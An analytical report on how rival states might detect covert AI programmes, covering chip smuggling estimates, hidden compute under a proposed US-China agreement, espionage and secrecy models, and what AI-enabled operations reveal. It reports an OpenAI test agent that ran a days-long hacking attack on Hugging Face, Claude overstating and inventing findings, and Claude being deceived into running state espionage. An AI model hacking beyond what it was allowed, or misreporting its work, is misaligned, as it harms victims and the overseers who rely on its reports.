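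A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Taking the midpoint of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, and then 80% of the total for accuracy, reduces the 282,000 H100e in the database to about 150,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e |
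| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Changing only the detection rate produces results that cover nearly the whole published interval for diversion. Better evidence about how many smugglers escape notice could change the estimated total severalfold, while indicting another small smuggler would hardly affect it.

A government may have some of that evidence. The Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public, so officials knew about a large diversion that outside researchers could not have counted. American intelligence may therefore have a narrower range than Epoch AI.

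For a covert programme, however, 25% is probably too high. Sellers in the Chinese market are visible because they want customers, and a ministry buying for itself would not have to advertise. Chips smuggled in violation of American law have also not necessarily been hidden by the Chinese state. Many went to ordinary companies, and nothing in these cases shows that a secret government project controls a large share of them.

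### Contracts and customs records

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched government contracts and trade data for restricted Nvidia chips in a study published on 9 September. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and reported that some of the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

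Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, buyers often included them in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. For example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips, which have been banned from export to China since October 2022. The stated purpose was a communications management platform. Some of the examples are weaker evidence, such as that of Shanghai Maritime University, because it had only invited bids for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards, for use in controlling a container terminal remotely.

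C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The gap must be very large, because the 50 shipments are worth about 0.5 per cent of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. Such records are better for identifying routes and companies than for measuring the total. They also show that some Chinese institutions buy restricted chips without much effort to hide it. A covert programme would presumably hide its purchases more carefully.

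### A hidden stock under an agreement

Smuggling estimates cover a world where neither government has to account for its chips to the other. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended plan, Plan A, would instead put almost all AI chips into declared data centres that each side lets the other audit. Inspectors at the factories would check that new chips went there too.

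The AI Futures Project also estimated that a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the agreement could gain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted under the project's follow-up post, *Plan A*.

Discussion of the scenario also includes two absolute figures that at first seem to conflict. One reader gave the median estimate as 1.5 million H100e, while members of the project have described a storyline in which the covert project has about 500,000. They put the world's stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If the agreement begins around then, both figures fall within the interval:

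| | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the storyline | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median quoted in discussion | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

According to a reply to the reader, the 1.5 million is the figure "before accounting for detection". The 500,000 is an assumption for one version of the story, not a revised median.

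Astral Codex Ten gives rounder figures, in which the two governments can trace all but 1.5% of existing chips. The post later applies the same percentage to China's own chips, which would be a much smaller amount. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, puts China's share of world compute before the agreement at 8%, or about 16 million H100e on these numbers. Only 240,000 would be hidden if China concealed 1.5% of that. To hide 1.5 million, China would have to divert more than 9% of its own stock or get the chips from elsewhere.

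These estimates assume far more access than espionage provides. Under Plan A, American inspectors could compare Chinese factory output with the chips in declared buildings and demand an explanation for any discrepancy. A spy might steal the production figures but would have no complete declaration of China's chips to compare them with. Without any such agreement, smugglers alone may have moved 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the high end of the interval.

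Even with inspections, some doubt would remain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but still considers it a significant challenge to give each side justified confidence that the other has no secret project using undeclared chips. The project's estimate refers to "unambiguous" evidence, but an intelligence service could have good reasons for suspicion long before it had enough proof to justify ending a treaty.

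### What a shortage of chips costs

Whether a hidden stock of this size matters depends on what its owner wants to do with it. The AI Futures Project is mainly worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. These systems need chips to run, to carry out experiments and to train new models. The AI Futures Project guesses that having a tenth of the compute would make this process six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

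Members of the project assume that about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have 200 times less than that half. If every tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor, the slowdown is:

Slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the compute ratio)

The logarithm of 200 is about 2.3, and 6^2.3 is about 62. Progress that would take a year with the larger stock would therefore take the covert project about 60 years. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts and for both ends of the 80% interval.

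| Covert project's compute | Times less than 100 million H100e | Slowdown if 3.5 per tenfold cut | If 6 | If 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100e | 10 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 million H100e | 33 | 7 | 15 | 24 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 67 | 10 | 26 | 44 |
| 500,000 H100e | 200 | 18 | 62 | 120 |

The row for 3 million corresponds to hiding 1.5% of the world's chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's conclusion that such a stock would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is consistent with the table, which gives 15 years for a process that would otherwise take one. Members of the project gave a covert effort about a 10% chance of surpassing the best human experts undetected before 2040, and the agreement itself about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

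The figure of 60 is still a rough extrapolation from a guess about a much smaller cut. With 200 times less compute, some important experiments might be impossible, which would make the slowdown worse. On the other hand, the comparison is with all the world's AI research, and no single company would control all of it. A developer with a fifth of the world's AI research compute would have 40 times as much as the covert project. By the same formula, the project would progress about 18 times more slowly than that developer.

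A slow project could also be dangerous. The 500,000 H100e in the storyline is about three-quarters of what xAI had at the end of 2025. With the better training methods of 2029, a ministry could probably use that much compute to train a model at least as good at hacking as the best of 2026. The project would be unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, but its model might be able to break into neglected systems.

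### If algorithms or weights leak

The slowdown applies to a project that does its own research. A covert project that can copy better training methods from others needs fewer chips for the same result. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years (3⁵). A project with 200 times less compute could then match today's best models in roughly five years by copying every improvement, instead of taking 60 times as long to make the improvements itself. The best legal models would have advanced by then, unless an agreement held them back.

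Plan A makes copying easier because it requires companies to publish their research. Forethought points out that a cheat could quickly gain an advantage by using published methods that the agreement forbids everyone else to use. To limit this, the project would slow the development of new algorithms and let legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, because a covert project could copy an idea but not a data centre. Forethought would rather start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. It concedes that software is likely to leak, and suggests better security and methods that work only at large scale or on particular hardware.

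Its reason for limiting chips is that a state could also cheat with the ones it has declared. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, the hundredfold growth could shorten an explosion from a year to two weeks. A perfect count of the chips would not prevent this, because it would show where they are but not what they are computing. The auditors would have to detect the change of use within days.

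In the discussion of AI 2040, some readers doubted that chips would remain a limit. One argued that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another noted that, if a human brain performs about a thousand trillion calculations a second, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million brains. This is a real possibility, but somebody would have to discover how to make a computer learn as efficiently as a brain. A third reader replied to the first, without giving a source, that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. Members of the project think sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute are rare. If one occurred, counting chips would reveal little, because almost any state could hide as many as it needed.

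A project can also learn from a finished model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. This requires access to the better model but not to its weights. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* says that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly did this with American models. Anthropic claims that distillation and smuggled chips together have kept China close behind the frontier, and that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a stake in this estimate, because it competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls. The AI Futures Project still lists how to better limit the gains from distillation as an open question.

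Stolen weights would help a covert project most, because it could use all its chips to run or improve the model. The slowdown would then affect only its progress beyond the stolen model. In the scenario, the developers stop making their models more capable until they are confident that nobody can steal the weights, a point they reach in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says this date could be later without harming the plan, but the plan partly depends on the governments eventually agreeing about whether such theft is possible.

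## People, communications and silence as sources

Satellite images and chip counts can show that a state is able to train a frontier model. A rival usually needs somebody inside the programme, or copies of its staff's messages, to learn what the state wants the model for, how the model did in its latest tests and when anyone plans to use it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on dangerous AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at detecting covert projects.

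One reason is that much AI research leaves almost nothing to photograph. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100e to develop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher co-wrote, proposes banning unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100e, so a team could do such work illegally without exceeding the chip limit. The team would need far more chips to test whether its ideas still worked at full scale.

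### What an insider can add

An employee who secretly works for a foreign service and stays in the job can report for years and answer follow-up questions. A defector can speak freely, but their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. A whistleblower goes to a journalist or an official body, usually to stop the work rather than to help a rival, but rivals can also read whatever the journalist publishes.

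Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, gives examples of information that only a human source might be able to obtain: files on computers with no outside connection, the intentions of foreign leaders, and the workings of an "off-switch" that its designers have hidden from the AI it controls. CIA case officers recruit and run human sources. Mulligan, a former case officer, worries that many of them would not recognise valuable information about AI if they heard it, and wants all of them to have basic training in the subject.

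The traditional motives for spying are money, ideology, blackmail and ego. Mulligan thinks AI staff may have a less common motive, because many of them have doubts about their own work. An appeal to help America beat China might persuade some. Others care much more about whether AI will kill everyone, and he suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. He doesn't describe anyone recruited this way, and his article is mostly about what intelligence officers should do.

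To encourage whistleblowers, Scher proposes secure channels, money, and asylum for them and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under an agreement, inspectors could also interview researchers. Without one, a foreign government can still offer money and asylum, but an employee has to find a safe way to accept.

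Insiders can also lie. Mulligan points out that a source who has lost his access can give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and his own past reports, and ask it for plausible new secrets. The source can also fake supporting photographs and documents, which used to require an intelligence agency's help. Mulligan cites an AI system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98%, if ten sources in a thousand were lying, the system would catch nearly all ten but wrongly accuse about twenty honest people.

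### Messages, networks and payments

Researchers keep records of their ideas and experiments because the work is too difficult to do from memory. A foreign intelligence service that gets into a laboratory's network can read training plans and arguments about what went wrong, as well as test scores. The scores may mislead, because a team may have chosen an easy test or exaggerated its results to please a minister. A service that also copies the model's weights can test the model itself.

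A programme can keep its most important computers off any network, but its staff still communicate by telephone. Even when an intelligence service can't read their messages, it may be able to see who contacts whom. If a general suddenly starts calling a machine-learning professor every week, the calls are evidence of military interest in AI.

Mulligan imagines a state that protects its real calls by generating ten convincing fakes for each one. An intercepted call would then have a one in eleven chance of being real. A human source who knew that two officials had spoken on Tuesday, but not what they said, could help an intelligence service pick out the real recording. Mulligan does not claim that any state generates such fakes.

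Scher also recommends financial records, which can reveal chip rentals and hiring. If a small company with no products rented thousands of chips and paid high salaries to specialists in software flaws, that would suggest it was building a hacking model, though it might also be an ordinary security firm that hasn't launched yet. An analyst would want to know where its money came from.

Meeting a human source is becoming more dangerous. Cameras can record a case officer's route to a hiding place, and the security service can search the recordings weeks later for whoever collected the package. Mulligan expects AI to make such searches easy, and drones to follow known officers around the clock. He thinks this surveillance has limits, because people drop paper cups in every city every day and no system could tell which cup contains a memory card. A security service could, however, check every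 cup dropped by someone it already suspects. These methods will probably hurt foreign services most in countries that already watch their citizens closely.

### When researchers fall silent

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on nuclear weapons. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start building a bomb. Flyorov had a personal reason to notice the gap, because in 1940 he and a colleague had reported in an American journal that uranium can split spontaneously. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books describes their paper as important to hundreds of physicists, but says it became publicly invisible after it appeared.

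Flyorov was right, but the silence had begun before there was a large bomb programme to hide. The historian Spencer Weart writes that one group of physicists tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939, and that the profession's self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year later. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, started only in 1942. At first, the missing papers reflected physicists' fear of a bomb rather than progress towards one.

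The Wilson Center, an American institute that publishes Soviet archive documents, attributes the small programme Stalin started in late 1942 and early 1943 both to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports. It is therefore hard to say how much difference Flyorov's letter made.

An analyst might try to interpret several kinds of silence in AI in the same way. Nobody has published a count of how often these silences have innocent causes, but for most kinds the share must be high.

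A researcher who stops publishing has usually changed jobs or joined a company that keeps its methods secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose there are 10,000, and a covert programme hires 100 of them, who all stop publishing. If 5% of the others also stop that year for ordinary reasons, that adds another 495, and only about one in six of the silent researchers will be working for the programme. Twenty people with complementary skills who stopped in the same month, none of them with a new employer, would be more suspicious. A state that knows Flyorov's story can also hide the silence by letting its scientists go on publishing minor work.

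Travel restrictions are less common and are also weak evidence of a secret programme. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. Both fears make sense for staff at a well-known commercial laboratory. The restrictions show that Beijing thinks its researchers know something valuable, but foreign governments could have guessed that without them.

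Models withheld from release are the weakest sign of the three. Every developer tests a model privately before selling it, so many laboratories have unreleased models at any moment. A firm may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run, unreliable or, like Mythos, good at hacking. Anthropic did announce Mythos, but a ministry with a covert programme would have no reason to announce its own model.

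Flyorov's evidence was better because researchers across a whole field had stopped publishing in several countries, just when its discoveries were the most exciting in physics. AI researchers still publish a great deal, so an analyst would have to notice a gap in one speciality among thousands of new papers.

### Two old programmes, one penetrated and one not

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The American public learned its purpose only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had known for years. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at the same laboratory, contacted the Soviets on his own initiative. The Americans did not know how much information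 had leaked. Codebreakers traced Fuchs from old Soviet messages after the war, and he confessed in 1950.

The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors. Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Western governments had some warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat and Western experts argued for years about whether that was true. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to Paris. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. By his account, Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees.

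The Soviets probably learned more about the Manhattan Project than the West learned about Biopreparat because they had willing sources and could meet them. Both programmes were huge, so the number of people involved can't explain the difference. The Manhattan Project had hired in a hurry from Western universities, where some scientists admired the Soviet Union and others thought no country should have the bomb alone. Fuchs could meet his courier in Santa Fe. Few Biopreparat scientists could travel, and one who wanted to talk would have had to find a foreigner without the secret police noticing. Biopreparat's laboratories also looked much like vaccine factories, so analysts could not be sure from satellite images what they were for.

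A covert AI programme could resemble either Biopreparat or Los Alamos. Data centres, like vaccine factories, have ordinary uses. But many of the best AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, have friends in rival companies and hold strong opinions about the dangers of AI, which makes them more like the physicists at Los Alamos. A state could recruit only people trained at home and forbid them to travel, but this would exclude some of the most talented. Even then, a foreign service can now break into an institute's network without meeting anyone who works there, a risk that Biopreparat largely escaped.

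### How long before somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come out long ago. The model assumes that N people know the secret and that each has the same small probability p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. After t years:

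Chance of exposure ≈ 1 − exp(−Npt)

Npt is the expected number of leaks in that time. One leak is enough to expose the secret, and the chance that there have been none is exp(−Npt).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each became public.

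| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

For 5,000 people over ten years, a p of 0.000004 gives an expected 0.2 leaks and an 18% chance of exposure. If p is ten times higher, the chance is 86%. The next table gives results for other numbers of people, with the FBI rate in the last column.

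| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.00004 | p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 8% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 33% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99% |
| 30,000 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

Grimes's own formula first calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, then uses that probability as if it were a rate. This makes little difference for small groups, giving 84% where the simpler version gives 86%. But because a probability cannot exceed 1, his formula never puts the chance of exposure within a year above 63%, even if a million people know.

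Critics found a worse mistake in how Grimes treated groups that shrink over time. In his original formula, the chance that the secret had already come out fell as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula and noted that results for a constant number of people did not change. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, attacked the mathematics, and one critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also called the values Grimes had put into the model "completely unsupportable".

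The choice of values is the bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, when nobody knows how many never did. The thousands of people who worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher, for example, kept their work secret for decades after the war. Leaving out such cases makes p too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole agencies. The 30,000 people he counted for PRISM were the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about it, and including them makes p too low. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

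Hagen adds that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden had to flee the country to reveal PRISM. He also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets had not taken part in them, but points out that they did work for the institutions involved. A leak may also fail to expose a secret if the public dismisses it as a rumour.

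Biopreparat is a useful check on the model. If 30,000 people had known its purpose for 16 years, even the model's lowest value of p would give an 85% chance of exposure. If p were ten times higher, the chance would have passed 50% in about seven months. Either far fewer people understood the programme or Soviet controls kept p very low, and probably both.

A covert AI programme might need to trust only a few hundred people with the secret, while everyone else believed they were working on a weather service or a commercial chatbot. Scher expects AI systems to take over more of the research, so that number could fall further. But staff who think the project might end in catastrophe could be much more likely to leak.

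The model covers public exposure but not espionage. Fuchs and Hall told the Soviet Union about the bomb and had every reason to keep the American public from finding out. A rival needs only one well-placed source, and no one has estimated how likely an AI researcher is to become one. The chance that a rival knows could therefore be much higher than any figure in the table, and the state keeping the secret might not realise it.

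### Espionage against American AI firms

The best-documented case involves an insider, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while involved with technology companies in China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, but a foreign service with the same access could have learned a good deal about the company's plans.

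Other evidence is harder to check. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone had heard of an attack on a leading technology company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property, but it named neither the company nor the attacker. It also concluded that no AI laboratory could stop a capable state from stealing its model weights. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone of two flaws that would allow such a theft, and said that one had gone unfixed for months after someone reported it on OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated".

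Gladstone's sources thought security had improved somewhat over the previous year, and OpenAI has since announced stronger protection for its weights. But Scher wrote in June 2026 that company security was unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. A foreign service could therefore probably get into a less careful company.

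American firms are also easier to study legally. They hire from all over the world, their staff change jobs often, and employees who dislike a decision can call a reporter. A Chinese intelligence officer can read the resulting news stories and use them to choose whom to approach. The United States can still keep some secrets, as it did with PRISM for six years.

China is a harder target for human sources. The state watches foreign officials closely, controls the press and can stop its researchers from travelling. Chinese companies publish papers and open-weight models, so foreign analysts can learn a lot about the commercial laboratories, although DeepSeek surprised many of them in January 2025. A military programme would publish much less. An employee who had doubts about it could not take them to a newspaper, and if the state had kept his passport, he could not defect during a trip abroad,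 as Pasechnik did in Paris.

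## What the use of a capability gives away

Even if a programme's staff never talk, rivals can detect it once the state starts using its model, and how much they learn depends on the use. A model that helps diplomats prepare for negotiations leaves no trace outside their ministry, but one that breaks into foreign networks leaves records on machines the state does not control. The main uses, roughly from least to most revealing, are private analysis, faster research, codebreaking, influence campaigns, hacking and open combat.

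### Four separate discoveries

Any use of a capability may let a rival discover that something happened, who was responsible, that an AI system did it, and that the system was better than anyone outside had known. A rival can make one of these discoveries without making the next.

In July 2026, intruders entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, the company concluded that AI agents, models that plan and carry out actions with software tools, had run the whole attack, and it announced this on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know who had sent the agents, or whether they ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight one.

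The rest of the information came from OpenAI, which admitted on 21 July that the agents were models it had been testing, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks. If the agents had belonged to a state that kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have known about the attack and the agents, but might never have learned about the unreleased model.

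A state can also hide how capable its model is by attacking only easy targets, though it then has to leave the hardest ones alone. If a ministry uses its best model against a neglected server with a two-year-old flaw, the server's owner sees an attack that many criminals could have managed. The attack reveals that something happened, and perhaps that the ministry was responsible, but rivals still underestimate the model.

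### Private analysis and faster research

Suppose a trade ministry has its model read everything a rival's officials have published and predict how much they will concede in talks. Only the rival's negotiators can notice an effect, when the ministry keeps guessing their limits correctly. They will probably suspect a spy or an intercepted telephone call first. The guesses could also be lucky, since a ministry that normally guesses right half the time would be right in at least nine out of ten talks about 1% of the time. A longer run of correct guesses would rule out luck but not a spy. The rival would need a source inside the ministry or access to its files to learn that AI was responsible.

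If a state uses AI to speed up weapons research, the effect becomes visible later, when a new missile flies or a new submarine puts to sea. A rival can watch the tests but can't tell from them how the engineers reached the result. The state may have hired more people, started earlier than anyone thought or stolen a design, as the Soviet Union did from Los Alamos. Sudden progress in several unrelated fields without extra hiring would be harder to explain, because secrets stolen from a foreign missile bureau wouldn't help engineers improve submarine batteries.

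AI research is easier to hide than weapons research because a new model doesn't need a test range. Its owner can use it to improve the next model, and outsiders see nothing until somebody releases a model or uses one against them.

### Codebreaking

A state can record encrypted messages from a cable and decrypt them at home without touching the rival's computers. The rival notices only if the state acts on what it reads. If a coastguard stops three secret arms shipments in a row, the sender will consider an informer, a tracking device and a careless radio operator. Even if the sender concludes that someone has read its messages, it has more ordinary explanations than a mathematical breakthrough, such as a stolen key or a badly written program. It would seriously suspect AI only if the encryption was sound and its staff had used it properly. Even then, it would have to consider quantum computers,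 which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster and could one day break some current ciphers.

A state can also reveal what it knows by protecting its own messages. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive American military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Anthropic had published theoretical findings about encryption earlier that week, but an official told the Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery. He would not name the companies behind that discovery.

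A foreign analyst could conclude that the American government knew of a weakness that the public did not, but could not tell how serious it was. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA and two other agencies also declared that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The NSA had already been urging the same upgrade because of quantum computers, so its order to hurry is only weak evidence of a powerful AI capability. A government that warned just a few of its own offices would give away even less but leave its companies exposed.

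### Influence campaigns

An influence campaign has to be visible because its posts can persuade only people who read them. Besides the posts, the social media company can see which accounts registered together, share a connection or post at the same times. These patterns can expose a network of fake accounts without showing that AI wrote the posts. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, employed hundreds of people to pose as ordinary users long before language models could do it. Some accounts that look coordinated belong to real people who agree with one another.

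Operators sometimes reveal their use of AI by mistake. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had stopped five covert campaigns, and that some operators had published the model's refusals. Without such mistakes, AI writing is hard to distinguish from human writing. Accounts that argue with thousands of people individually, in several languages and at all hours, would be stronger evidence of AI, because a state would need a very large staff to do this without it.

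A developer can catch a campaign earlier if the operators use its service. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and shut down influence campaigns, state surveillance and work on conventional weapons this way. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes research by the security company TrendAI, including its findings on Iranian-linked groups that used AI to write political posts for fake British accounts.

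Leaked documents can reveal a capability before anyone has caught it in use. In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 leaked pages from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents appear to show an AI system for targeting propaganda at individuals, as well as files on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed this account, and the documents did not establish that the company had run such a campaign in the United States.

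A campaign's persuasiveness is the hardest thing to find out. If a governing party loses three points before an election, the cause may be prices, a scandal or a good speech by its opponent rather than the campaign. Investigators could therefore expose a state's fake accounts without learning that its model was far more persuasive than they thought.

### GTG-1002

Hacking leaves more evidence than propaganda does, on the target's machines and, if the attacker rents its model, with the model's developer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, for espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it.

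The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then examined the networks, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

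According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to intrusion, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

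The company inferred the AI's share from the pace and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times Claude received thousands of requests, at several operations a second, too fast for someone typing questions and reading the answers. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. A victim could not have seen that imbalance, and because the group relied mostly on open-source security tools, the victim's own records would have looked much like those of a human attack.

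The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. The company took ten days to map it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It published the case on 13 November, about two months after detection. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) dates the start of the attack to mid-September, but Anthropic's full account gives mid-September only as when the company detected it. The group could have been active for some time before then.

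Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the case

Outside experts wanted more evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked in Fox Business how the company had noticed the attack, how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed, and which agencies and companies were among the targets. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, but no independent agency had confirmed this, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "unfounded speculation".

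Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that other specialists doubted how much the AI had done alone. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could get. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (details, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other organisations could look for in their own records).

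Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the claim that somebody used Claude to break into networks, because the company had the requests and contacted the victims. The estimate of 80% to 90% depends on records that outsiders could not examine, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful. The link to the Chinese state is even harder to check. The case revealed nothing about a secret Chinese model, since the group used an American product that anyone could buy.

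A later Russian case is better supported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole drone technology and exported hundreds of gigabytes of data. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected.

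Microsoft had already described part of the same operation in July, and in August linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* notes that Microsoft also thought AI had helped with a significant part of the work. Both accounts are more credible because the two companies agree, though Anthropic knew of the public reports when it named the same group.

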